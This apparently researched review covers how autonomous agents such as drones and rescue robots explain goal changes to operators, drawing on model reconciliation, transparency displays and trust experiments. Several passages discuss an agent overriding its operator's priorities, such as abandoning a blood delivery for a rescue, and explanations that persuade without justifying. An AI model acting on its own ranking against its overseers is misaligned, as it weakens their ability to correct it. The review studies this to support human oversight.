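Fouilhé and colleagues leave the choice among such options to the user, and their software has no access to how much the user values each goal. This works well for planning before a mission, but an agent that changes its goal autonomously has to rely on its own ranking.

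### Model reconciliation

These methods describe consequences within the agent's model, but the operator may be puzzled because their own picture of the situation is different. In *model reconciliation*, the agent explains its plan by correcting that picture. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the formal definition. The agent's model M^R contains the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs, as well as the initial state and the goal. M^H is the human's approximation of that model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The agent's plan π* needs explaining when

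C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R) but C(π*, M^H) > C*(M^H),

which means that it is the best plan in the agent's model but not in the human's.

Let Γ(M) be the model written as a set of single statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An explanation is a set of edits to the human's model, each of which adds a statement that M^R contains or deletes one that it doesn't. The result is a corrected model M′. The explanation is *complete* if π* is the best plan there. The *minimally complete explanation* makes the fewest edits:

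minimise |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(M^H)| subject to C(π*, M′) = C*(M′),

where Δ collects the statements that appear in one model but not the other.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. The user knows neither requirement and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. But if the user later learns that the torso must be low too, the plan will look wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that remains complete whatever else the user learns about the robot's model.

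Several explanations can tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value formally equivalent corrections differently, so the smallest explanation isn't always the most useful.

Four grants from the Office of Naval Research, which also sponsors Aha's group, and one from NASA supported the 2017 work.

### The smallest correction for the drone

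To apply the definition to the rescue, suppose that the drone must return home and that the cost of a plan is its fuel plus a penalty for each goal it leaves undone. The penalties, also illustrative, are 100 for leaving the driver and 20 for leaving the parcel. The operator lacks three facts:

- There is an injured driver at row 3, column 6.
- Carrying a person to the hospital takes six extra units of fuel.
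- A temporary no-fly zone adds one unit to the flight home from the drop-off, which the operator thinks takes 10.

| Plan | Drone's model | Operator's model | After learning about the driver | After also learning about the fuel for carrying a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, go home | 114 | **13** | 113 | 113 |
| Rescue, go home | **39** | Impossible | 33 | **39** |
| Rescue, deliver, go home | Impossible | Impossible | **19** | Impossible |
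| Deliver, rescue, go home | Impossible | Impossible | **19** | Impossible |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. At first, the operator expects a simple delivery, and a rescue makes no sense to them because they don't know anyone is hurt. An operator who learns only that a driver is badly hurt will expect the drone to do both jobs and ask why it didn't. Once the operator also knows about the extra fuel required, they can see that doing both needs 25 units and the drone has only 24, so rescue alone is the best plan.

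This is the only pair of facts that is sufficient, and no single fact is sufficient on its own. The no-fly zone is real but does not affect the decision, so the smallest sufficient correction leaves it out.

### Disagreements that facts can't settle

The operator accepted the rescue in this example because the drone and the operator used the same penalties. Now suppose that the parcel holds blood for a surgeon and that both know it. The drone's designers set the penalty for failing to deliver a medical parcel at 80, while the operator would set it at 120. Delivery costs 3 + 11 + 100 = 114 for both. Rescue costs 19 + 80 = 99 by the drone's figures and 19 + 120 = 139 by the operator's. The drone therefore prefers rescue and the operator prefers delivery, even though they agree on all the facts.

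More facts of the kind in the table won't end this disagreement. The rescue is best only if the penalty for the parcel is below 95, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

The algorithm can still produce an explanation, because it can correct goals and costs as well as other statements. It can replace 120 with 80 in the operator's model, which makes the rescue the best plan in that model. This is accurate as a report about the drone. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats the model being corrected as the human's estimate of the robot's model, so the operator has learned how the drone's designers weighed the parcel. But this gives the operator no reason to adopt the designers' figure. Even with all the agent's facts, this operator would have chosen the delivery. An explanation can therefore be formally complete and still describe an unwarranted goal change.

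An operator judging the drone's change of goal would find the threshold more useful than the correction. The drone could report that it values the blood at 80 and the driver at 100, and that it would have delivered the blood if it had valued the blood at more than 95. The operator could then see how close the decision was and which number to dispute.

Some disagreements that seem to be about values arise because the agent lacks a fact. If the drone wrongly thought it was carrying an ordinary parcel, a correction from the operator might change its plan. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the person may respond by trying to change the robot's model, but their algorithm only moves the human's model towards the robot's. If the drone had mistaken a training exercise for a real crash, it would pass that mistake on to the operator when it corrected the operator's model.

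### Testing model reconciliation with people

In a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies based on a search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside have different maps because rubble has blocked some routes and opened others.

In one study, 22 people took the robot's role and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 people asked only to show that the plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The 10 who were also asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many of those who weren't asked to be brief added written comments.

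In the other study, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

This tests judgement more directly than a trust questionnaire does, but it doesn't show that people can catch a bad plan. Participants thought accepting an impossible plan would lose them 400 points, but the set contained no impossible plans. Some explanations covered only the actions in the robot's plan, which can make an optimal plan look merely workable, and for those the researchers counted "merely workable" as correct. So the result shows that people draw the conclusion the corrections support, which may not be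 true of the plan. Although the maps differed, the goals never did, so nobody had to judge a goal change.

A robot could also try to avoid explaining itself by doing what the human expects, but in this study that led to higher-cost plans. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that were optimal on the human's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of those plans about a third of the time.

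### How long the computation takes

Comparing plans is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues measured how much longer a 1.9 GHz computer took to solve constrained versions of each planning problem than the original. The median increase was under four seconds for every problem, although the worst case was 117 seconds. Some constraints led to better plans, so a supervisor's objection can reveal a weakness in the plan as well as prompt a defence of it.

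Model reconciliation takes longer because the software searches through possible corrections and has to find the best plan in each corrected model. With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections, or 1,024 for ten. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues measured the search for a minimally complete explanation on four block-stacking problems. It took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and 48 seconds to 1 hour 54 minutes with ten.

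They also tried a shortcut that replaces the test for the best plan with simpler checks. On two of four logistics problems, it returned three corrections where the exact method needed five, so the explanation was shorter but incomplete. The exact test can be impossible to carry out for a drone with continuously changing fuel. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that finding the best plan is undecidable for such systems, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

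### Dialogue and language models

The 2017 definition also assumes that the agent knows the human's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic, because people would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. It uses dialogue instead, and covers differences between the person's and the robot's beliefs about the world as well as about whether a plan is optimal. An operator who asks the drone "Why are you at the hospital?" reveals that they don't know about the crash.

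Fouilhé and colleagues use planning software to work out which goals conflict, and language models only for the conversation. Several copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, suggest questions, translate the user's questions into formal ones and put the answers into words.

A study of 131 people compared explanations given through language models with those given through fixed menus and templates. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, a task with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and a best possible score of 27. People with the language models averaged 20.8 and those with templates 20.5, which was not a significant difference, but the language model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

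In the language-model group, but not in the template group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33). This may simply be because more engaged participants asked more questions and planned better.

When Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the translated questions, 91 were correct. Most of the errors led the software to ask for clarification or skip the planner, and users usually had to ask again. They did not measure whether the worded answers were correct, which matters because the model also selects which conflicts to mention. A drone's software could accurately report that rescue conflicts with delivery and return, then suggest giving up either the rescue or the delivery, without telling the operator with the van that the drone could give up the return instead.

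## When to explain, and how much, under time pressure and broken links

The drone at the car crash could send its operator a complete and accurate account of its reasons, but too late. Its designers have to decide whether it explains a goal change before, during or afterward, whether it volunteers the reason or waits for a question, and whether it explains every change or only some. Timing constrains the other choices, because a reason can help an operator stop a machine only if it arrives before the machine has finished acting.

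### A time budget for intervening

Suppose that an agent announces a goal change, and that the change becomes irreversible T seconds later. The operator can intervene only if

d₁ + n + r + c + q + s + d₂ < T.

Here d₁ is the time the agent's message takes to reach the operator, and d₂ is the time the operator's command takes to reach the agent. In between, the operator has to notice the message (n), read it (r), check it (c), decide (q) and send the command (s).

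At the crash, the point of no return is probably the moment the drone lifts the driver, since few operators would order it to put an injured person back down. Suppose the drone hovers for 60 seconds after its announcement and needs another 30 to land and take the driver on board, so that T = 90 seconds. These figures and the others in the example are illustrative.

| Step | Good link | Delayed link | No link |
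|---|---|---|---|
| Message reaches the operator | 1 s | 40 s | Never |
| Operator notices it | 5 s | 5 s | |
| Operator reads it | 5 s | 5 s | |
| Operator checks a photograph | 15 s | 15 s | |
| Operator decides | 10 s | 10 s | |
| Operator sends a command | 4 s | 4 s | |
| Command reaches the drone | 1 s | 40 s | Never |
| Total | 41 s | 119 s | |
| Compared with T = 90 s | 49 s to spare | 29 s short | No chance to intervene |

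With a good link, the operator might even have time to ask the ambulance service whether a crew is on its way. With the delayed link, a briefer explanation would not be enough, because the two delays take up 80 of the 90 seconds and leave only ten for work that takes 39. The drone could hover for another 30 seconds, which would give the operator one second to spare but use fuel and keep the driver waiting. Or it could send a first message as soon as it detects the wreck, before it has determined whether anyone is hurt. The operator could then start paying attention sooner, but would also hear about many empty wrecks.

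Extra detail sometimes saves time. The operator needs 15 seconds to look at the photograph, but if the drone hadn't sent one, requesting one over the delayed link would take another 80 seconds.

Delays also complicate the Army's practice of reporting an intended action and then carrying it out unless the commander forbids it. Over a poor link, silence could mean that the operator agrees, that the message never arrived or that a refusal is still on its way. An automatic receipt from the operator's console would help. In the delayed case, it would reach the drone after 80 seconds, and the drone could infer that a considered answer was unlikely to arrive in the remaining ten. It could then hover for longer, or treat itself as out of contact and follow whatever the operator had approved in advance.

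### Explaining before the mission and after it

Without a link, the agent can explain itself only before or after the mission. Before take-off, the drone's software can show its ranking of goals, and the operator has hours to question or change it. But the software can't show a diagnosis in advance. The operator of an underwater vehicle may know before it dives that it will retreat from any vessel it classifies as hostile, but not that it will mistake a friendly ship's sonar for an enemy's.

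Aha's underwater vehicles can be out of contact for weeks. One might retreat from sonar pings on day 3, give up the northern half of its survey on day 5 because of a strong current, and surface on day 14. By then the operator can't prevent either change but can still act on both. The survey change is partly reversible because the vehicle is still at sea and could return to the northern half. The retreat is over, but if the pings came from a hostile vessel, other ships may need to know. If the operator knows that a friendly ship was testing its sonar there on day 3, they can correct the rule that triggered the retreat before the vehicle dives again. The explanation may also affect who is held responsible for the missing data and how much the operator trusts the vehicle on its next mission.

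The order of the report matters if the vehicle can stay at the surface for only a few minutes. If it has changed its goal 20 times and the operator needs 39 seconds to review each change, a full review takes 13 minutes. Starting with the survey gap would make more sense than starting with the retreat, as a chronological report would, because the operator can still do something about the gap. Changes that affect neither this mission nor the next could go last.

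An agent can also explain a goal change while it is under way. The most useful thing it could add then is the deadline. An operator who knows that 90 seconds remain can decide whether to spend 15 of them on the photograph.

### The three levels of agent transparency

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what such a message should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from Mica Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model lists what an agent has to show so that a person can do the same for the agent's behaviour. Here are the three levels, with the drone's message for each, using the fuel figures from the earlier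 example:

1. *What the agent is doing*: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. "I'm taking an injured driver to the hospital and postponing the delivery."
2. *Why*: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it took into account. "The driver looks badly hurt, and a life comes before a parcel."
3. *What it expects to happen*: predicted results, the chances of success or failure, and how uncertain these are. "I'll have 14 units of fuel at the hospital, and delivering the parcel and flying home would take 16."

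In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but an agent can show any SAT level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome (levels 1 and 3) may inform a decision well enough.

Whether levels 1 and 3 are enough to explain a goal change depends on what the operator might object to. They let the operator judge the consequences of the change, but not whether the drone had good grounds for it. If the parcel holds blood for a surgeon, levels 1 and 3 reveal that the blood won't arrive, and the operator can object without hearing the drone's reasons. But if the drone has mistaken a training exercise for a crash, only level 2 would reveal the mistake. A photograph might be the quickest way to restore some of level 2.

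Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for displays that an operator can read faster than text. FLEX-IT, a prototype control system for unmanned vehicles, draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it. Another design shows a vehicle's fuel as an array of blocks, with a red line at the level where it has to refuel. When the operator considers a new plan, the display highlights the blocks the plan would use, so the operator can see whether they extend past the line. With such a display, the operator could see that an airlift would rule out the delivery before the drone picked up the driver.

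### The Autonomous Squad Member

The *Autonomous Squad Member* (ASM) is a ground robot, so far simulated, that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers on foot. It was one of seven projects in the Defense Department's Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. The Naval Research Laboratory and the company Knexus Research built its goal reasoning, and the Army Research Laboratory designed its display.

Soldiers under fire have no time to brief a robot, so the ASM has to work out for itself what is going on. Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe five components that run in a cycle:

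1. A *language interpreter* turns what the robot overhears into facts. If someone shouts "Enemy sniper", it records that there is a person with a sniper rifle who isn't on the robot's team.
2. A *diagnosis* component connects these facts to what the robot already knows, for example by matching the sniper to a person it has already detected. It also infers what each member of the squad is doing.
3. A *plan recogniser* compares these actions with a library of known plans to infer what the squad is trying to achieve.
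4. A *goal selector* chooses a goal for the robot that fits the squad's.
5. A *planner* works out how to achieve it.

The ASM bases its goal changes partly on what it infers its teammates are doing. If it misinterprets the squad's movements, it can choose a goal that doesn't fit the squad's actual plan.

The display has an "at a glance" panel with icons for the robot's current plan, its main motivator (the main reason for its current actions, such as saving time or resources) and the outcome it predicts. The display also shows the robot's estimate of what the squad is doing, which may be the quickest item for a soldier to check, because the soldier is part of the squad. If it shows the squad taking cover while they are marching, the soldier can spot the error without a photograph or a second sensor.

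The motivator icon reveals less. If the robot halts and shows the icon for resources, the soldier learns that the robot is saving something, but not whether it still intends to reach the rally point.

### Testing the robot's display

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested an early display on 45 students in three groups. The first group saw only the robot's current status. The second also saw which parts of the terrain helped or hindered it, and the third saw all of this plus the robot's predictions and their uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues expected each addition to improve the students' answers to questions about what the robot was doing. They found no significant differences in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose during the session only in the second group.

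In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (2016), Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues compared four displays while a robot and a simulated squad followed a route with obstacles. They report that participants trusted the robot most, and kept track of the situation best, when the display combined the robot's planned actions, reasons and predicted outcomes. Workload did not differ between the displays.

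The effect sizes come from an experiment that the team published a year later, as Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*. A review of the research programme, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), summarises the design and the results. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each of them used all four displays:

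- status and current goal
- the same, plus the main motivator
- the same, plus predictions
- the same, plus the uncertainty of the robot's information

Adding predictions to the motivator helped people understand the robot's reasoning and predict what it would do next, and increased their trust. The choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores for understanding the robot's reasoning (η² = 0.061) and about 10% for trust (η² = 0.097). Adding uncertainty information brought no further improvement. Every display gave people about the same awareness of what the robot was doing at that moment.

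Predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons even though the display gave no further reasons. Similarly, the drone's fuel forecast shows why the drone expects to drop the delivery. The 2015 experiment may have missed such effects because each student saw only one display, which makes a modest difference harder to detect.

These experiments tested whether people knew what the robot was doing and why, but not whether it was right to do it. Higher trust doesn't show that either. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency in general, because a display that reveals a machine is unreliable should lower trust. A later experiment that varied the same robot's reliability comes closer to testing judgement.

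However, extra information can increase workload. The 2018 review cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy helped people classify targets correctly but also increased their workload and slowed their decisions, which leaves less time for other tasks.

### How much a robot should say

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, compared four versions of a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each of the 72 participants worked with one version to search nine areas and bring eight victims to a drop zone in the right order within ten minutes.

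- The *silent* robot wrote only when it needed help.
- The *transparent* robot also reported what it was doing and what it had found.
- The *explaining* robot added reasons, for example that it was going to an area because it was the closest one nobody had searched.
- The *adaptive* robot gave most of its reasons only once, and with less than five minutes left it sent only the most important messages.

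Every participant played two rounds. In one, the person and the robot each had their own four victims. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or identify some of the children. Verhagen and colleagues paused each round twice to ask participants questions such as where the robot was and which areas it had searched.

| Robot | Correct answers, separate victims | Correct answers, shared victims |
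|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% |

With separate victims, participants with any talking robot did statistically significantly better than those with the silent one. With shared victims, only those with the explaining robot did. Participants with the adaptive robot scored within two points of that group, though, and their robot said less. Some questions differed between the rounds, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

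Participants trusted all three talking robots more than the silent one, and adding reasons didn't increase trust further. Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that reports or reasons added to workload. Sharing the victims raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4 on a 100-point scale and lowered team performance. How the robot communicated had no significant effect on team performance.

The robot's explanations did change what people left to it. Participants who worked with the explaining or the adaptive robot let it rescue more of the victims they had found themselves than participants with the silent robot did. But RescueBot asked for help when it reached its limits instead of making mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also lead people to rely on a robot that was wrong.

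RescueBot never changed its goal, so the adaptive rule would need some care in a machine that does. Suppose the drone has already explained one airlift and then finds a second crash. It could leave out that it ranks lives above parcels, because the operator now knows this. It would still have to report the new driver's injuries, which the operator can't infer from the first driver's.

### Volunteering a reason or waiting for a question

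Asking for a reason also takes the operator time. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, count at least five steps in asking a robot for information: working out what one needs to know, forming the question, sending it, watching for the answer and taking it in. Someone who receives the information unprompted only has to do the last two. Over the drone's delayed link, a question and its answer would also spend 80 seconds in transit.

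Chiou and colleagues tested this with 60 people, each paired with a robot that searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The participant watched the robot's video feed and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. A researcher secretly controlled the robot and sent its scripted messages. In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot met four blockages and four unexpected openings that led it off the agreed route. It explained these departures without being asked, only if asked, or never.

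Most people in the pilot did not ask for information, so the researchers added a fourth condition. In it, the robot also explained only if asked, but participants practised starting the conversation beforehand. The practice led them to ask more questions about the robot's location and progress, but no more "why" questions than the untrained group that had to ask.

The four groups did not differ significantly overall in how many victims they recorded correctly or how accurate their maps were. In a direct comparison, people whose robot volunteered explanations drew more accurate maps than people who had practised asking, but they did no better than people whose robot never explained anything.

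Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate number of explanations, together with a robot that volunteers information, works best. This conclusion rests largely on regressions across all the missions, in which both outcomes rose with the first few answered "why" questions and then fell. The regressions accounted for 21% of the variation in victims recorded and 15% of the variation in map accuracy. The evidence for "moderate" is weak for several reasons:

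- People who asked "why" many times may have done so because they were already lost.
- The count covers only answers to questions. The researchers counted volunteered reasons together with status updates as information that the robot had sent unprompted.
- For that unprompted information, the curve for victims recorded bends the other way, so a middling amount went with lower scores than a large one.

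Participants also had little need for explanations, because they could usually see the blocked corridor on the video feed and every departure was a detour towards the same goal. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more where the robot's goals and the person's could diverge, as they could after a goal change.

To volunteer an explanation, the robot must also predict what will surprise the person. Chiou and colleagues assumed that people would want an explanation whenever the robot left the planned route. The drone that flew around the lake could not have assumed even that, because it had no way of knowing that its operator expected a straight line. Goal changes are easier to recognise, because an agent with a trace has an entry for each one. The pilot suggests that an agent that waits for questions will often get none, so a reasonable default would be to volunteer a reason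 for each goal change that the operator can still reverse, and to answer questions about everything else.

### One operator and many machines

The time budget allowed five seconds for noticing the message. Failures to reroute drones in 2014 research by Gartenberg and colleagues, cited by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, suggest that this is optimistic for someone in charge of several vehicles. If the drone's operator took 60 seconds instead, the total over the good link would rise from 41 to 96 seconds, leaving no chance to intervene.

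Simultaneous messages can also leave the operator too little time to answer them all. Suppose five drones change their goals at the same moment, each 90 seconds before it must act, and the operator spends 39 seconds on each. Over the good link, the first drone gets its answer after 41 seconds and the second after 80. The third would have to wait 119, so three of the five act without a decision from the operator. The software could at least sort the messages by deadline and by how much is at stake. If all five drones are avoiding the same new no-fly zone, one message could cover them all, provided it also mentions any drone doing something different.

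The Army Research Laboratory has tried using a software agent, *RoboLeader*, to coordinate several robots and deal with the operator on their behalf. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, RoboLeader reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their performance. But when it had a high level of autonomy, operators became complacent and relied on it too readily. An operator who deals only with RoboLeader may also miss information from one robot that contradicts RoboLeader's summary.

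A *swarm* is a large group of robots that coordinate mainly by reacting to their neighbours, and it may have no intermediary. If most of a swarm leaves its search area, there may be no single decision to explain and no trace entry that records a change of goal. The software could still report, for instance, that 30 of 40 robots have left because they registered smoke. The operator would also need to know whether each robot detected the smoke itself. If all 30 did, that is strong evidence of a fire, but if one faulty sensor raised the alarm and the other 29 robots copied it from their neighbours, the operator has only one reading to go on.

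## What explanations do to trust after an unexpected departure

A timely message may change what the operator thinks of the machine as well as what they do next. Researchers have mostly studied the first effect. They have a robot do something unexpected, vary what it tells people about the event, and ask how much they trust the robot before and after. Explanations usually raise trust ratings, but how much and how soon depends on what the robot did and the cause it gives.

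### Trust, its loss and its repair

In this research, *trust* commonly means being willing to rely on an agent at some risk to oneself, expecting it to help reach a shared goal. Questionnaires often divide trust into three judgements, following Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust in organisations. *Ability* is whether the agent has the skills for the task, *benevolence* is whether it looks after the person's interests, and *integrity* is whether it keeps to principles the person accepts. If a drone abandoned a blood delivery to rescue a driver, its operator might rate its ability high and its benevolence low.

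A *trust violation* is an event that lowers these ratings, and *trust repair* is whatever the machine does to raise them again. Repair isn't always desirable, because a machine that has just revealed a serious fault deserves less trust.

Four experiments put people in a position close to that of someone whose machine departs from its orders, but only one involves a goal change. *Explanations and trust* (Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, 2023) and *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied robots that kept their goal and changed only their route. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot that put off helping its teammate so that it could first evacuate someone else, which counts as a goal change here because the robot postponed one goal in favour of another. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues,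 2025) included no goal change, but in one version the explanation revealed that the robot had put speed ahead of the participant's safety.

| Experiment | People | Their part in the mission | When the explanation came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and colleagues (2023) | 148, online | Watched videos of the robot | In a debriefing after the search |
| Kox and colleagues (2024) | 82, mostly university students | Had to stay close to the robot | As the robot left the route |
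| Webb and colleagues (2025) | 38, of whom 24 took part online | Could call the robot, but not make it come at once | As the robot declined to help |
| Kox and colleagues (2025) | 44 students | Had to stay close to the robot and could not reply to it | Shortly after an explosion |

Participants in these experiments could not overrule the robot, so their ratings measure what they thought of a departure they had to accept. They also had little at stake, and most were unlike the people who would supervise such machines.

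### A new route to the same goal

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo showed participants a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned path in one search and left it in the next. The robot and a human held a debriefing after each search, and after the departure the robot's explanation took one of four forms. Ratings of trust, ability, benevolence and integrity all fell after the departure, but they fell least when the robot explained that it had left the path because of something it noticed in its surroundings.

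After the departure, people also assigned more of the responsibility to the robot and less to the human. A military supervisor who did the same would be mistaken, since Army commanders remain responsible for what they delegate.

In a study by Kox and colleagues, each participant walked through a virtual landscape with a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a set time, counting possible explosives on the way. Participants were told to follow the planned route strictly because the team had coordinated it with the helicopter pilot. On a training run, the robot took that route and crossed the river by a bridge. On the mission itself, it turned off early because the river had dried up and it could cross the bed, but the participant could not see the river from that point.

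For half of the participants, the robot gave short spoken updates throughout, and at the turn it announced, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up". For the others, it said nothing. The average rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.1 before the turn to 4.6 after it, and nearly all of this fall came from people whose robot was silent. Straight after the turn, the two groups were 1.2 points apart. The explanation did not add to people's workload.

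Only the robot that explained itself could speak, so its voice might have helped it keep people's trust. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely, because the spoken updates made no difference on the training run, when everything went to plan. The effect of giving a reason is harder to separate from the effect of announcing the turn. A robot that said only "turning right" might also have kept some trust, because people would have known that it meant to turn. Lyons and colleagues' comparison of four explanations suggests that the reason matters too.

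The robot's message mentioned only the river and left out whether leaving the route would disrupt the wider operation. An operator would want to know that, and a subordinate under mission command would have to consider it. Participants had heard that the route mattered to the helicopter pilot, but their ratings held up anyway, which suggests that they did not need a complete justification to keep trusting the robot.

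### Outcome bias

At the river, half of the participants in each group read that the bed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that quicksand had formed, the team had missed the supply drop and the mission had failed. Final ratings were 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. By then, the advantage of the robot that had explained itself had fallen to 0.8 points, so the outcome affected ratings about twice as much as the explanation did.

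The explanation protected trust to a similar degree whether the robot then failed or succeeded. Kox and colleagues had expected failure to damage trust more after a silent turn than after an explained one, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.445). With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People whose robot explained the turn and then failed ended up trusting it about as much as people whose robot turned silently and succeeded (the difference was not significant, p = 0.138).

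*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. The two versions of the mission were identical until the river. The robot made the same observation, took the same turn and, if it spoke, gave the same reason. The turn was therefore equally warranted in both versions, but the ratings were far apart.

Part of that gap is reasonable. The quicksand showed that the robot had misjudged the riverbed, so a supervisor should rely less on its next report about a river. Consistent with this, the outcome affected ratings of ability more than ratings of integrity. The supervisor has to judge separately whether the turn was sensible given what the robot had detected and whether its detection is reliable, but a trust score combines the two judgments.

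In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was also partly wrong, since the river had not fully dried up. The explanation still seems to have kept its advantage after participants learned this. If so, a mistaken explanation can protect trust about as well as a correct one, at least after a single departure.

Kox and colleagues point out that their participants depended on the robot and had few ways to respond to it. Following Lyons and colleagues, they propose that in practice a robot should either ask permission before it does something unplanned or act only under conditions that people have agreed on in advance. Either would give the supervisor a say before the robot turned and before the result could influence their opinion.

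### A robot that declines to help

A teammate is immediately worse off when a robot puts their request second, whereas a new route to the same goal may not affect them. Webb and colleagues built a firefighting game in which the player and a robot search a building. The player can put out some fires alone but needs the robot for others. Halfway through, the player calls for help and the robot does not come for 30 seconds, because it is helping another character out of the building, which the player cannot see.

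Half of the 38 participants received only the message "I'm busy." The others received a message saying that the robot couldn't come at once and giving the reason, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points during the roughly 20-minute game.

| | Just before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
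| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by almost half in both groups, and knowing the reason made little difference to this initial drop. The groups' ratings diverged only as the game went on. By the end, players who knew the reason had nearly returned to their earlier rating, while the others had recovered about half of what they lost, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026).

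Webb and colleagues suggest that people may react emotionally to a refusal first and think about the reason later. The robot's behavior probably also contributed, because in both groups it came back after 30 seconds and helped for the rest of the game. Players who knew about the evacuation could see that as a return to normal, while players who had heard only "I'm busy" had less reason to expect the robot to come the next time.

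The order of events matters when a supervisor has limited time. At the crash, the drone's operator had about 90 seconds to intervene, and an explanation may not improve their trust in that time. That isn't necessarily bad, because an operator can be annoyed with a robot and still understand that it should finish an evacuation. A single trust score would not show this understanding.

A longer questionnaire, which participants filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.4 points in the group without a reason (from 70.6 to 64.2) and by 5.8 points in the group with one (from 72.2 to 66.4). Webb and colleagues count this in favour of explaining, because only the first group's fall was statistically significant. But the two falls are almost the same size, and with 19 people in each group, a small difference can decide whether a result is significant. Ratings of integrity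 and of acting as part of the team did rise with the explanation and fall without it.

The experiment also compared a poor and rather rude explanation, "I'm busy", with a better one, so it doesn't show how players would have reacted to silence. Players also couldn't check whether the explanation was true. The evacuation was real within the game, but if a robot stuck behind a door had sent the same message, the players' ratings would presumably have recovered in the same way.

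### Harm by error and harm by choice

An honest explanation of a goal change usually has to mention a priority, such as saving a life before delivering a parcel. The later experiment by Kox and colleagues suggests that people like this kind of explanation less than an admission of error.

Participants acted as scouts in a simulated military area with hidden explosives. A partner with a detector led the way and told them where to go. For 22 participants the partner was a soldier, and for the other 22 it was a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly steered from the next room. After the second instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone, and the partner explained what had happened. Each participant played two missions and heard a different explanation in each.

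In the error version, the partner admitted that it had advised the scout wrongly and explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the choice version, it said, "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving." In both versions, the partner acknowledged that it had exposed the scout to danger. The table gives the average ratings out of five for the soldier and the robot together.

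| Explanation | Judgement | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

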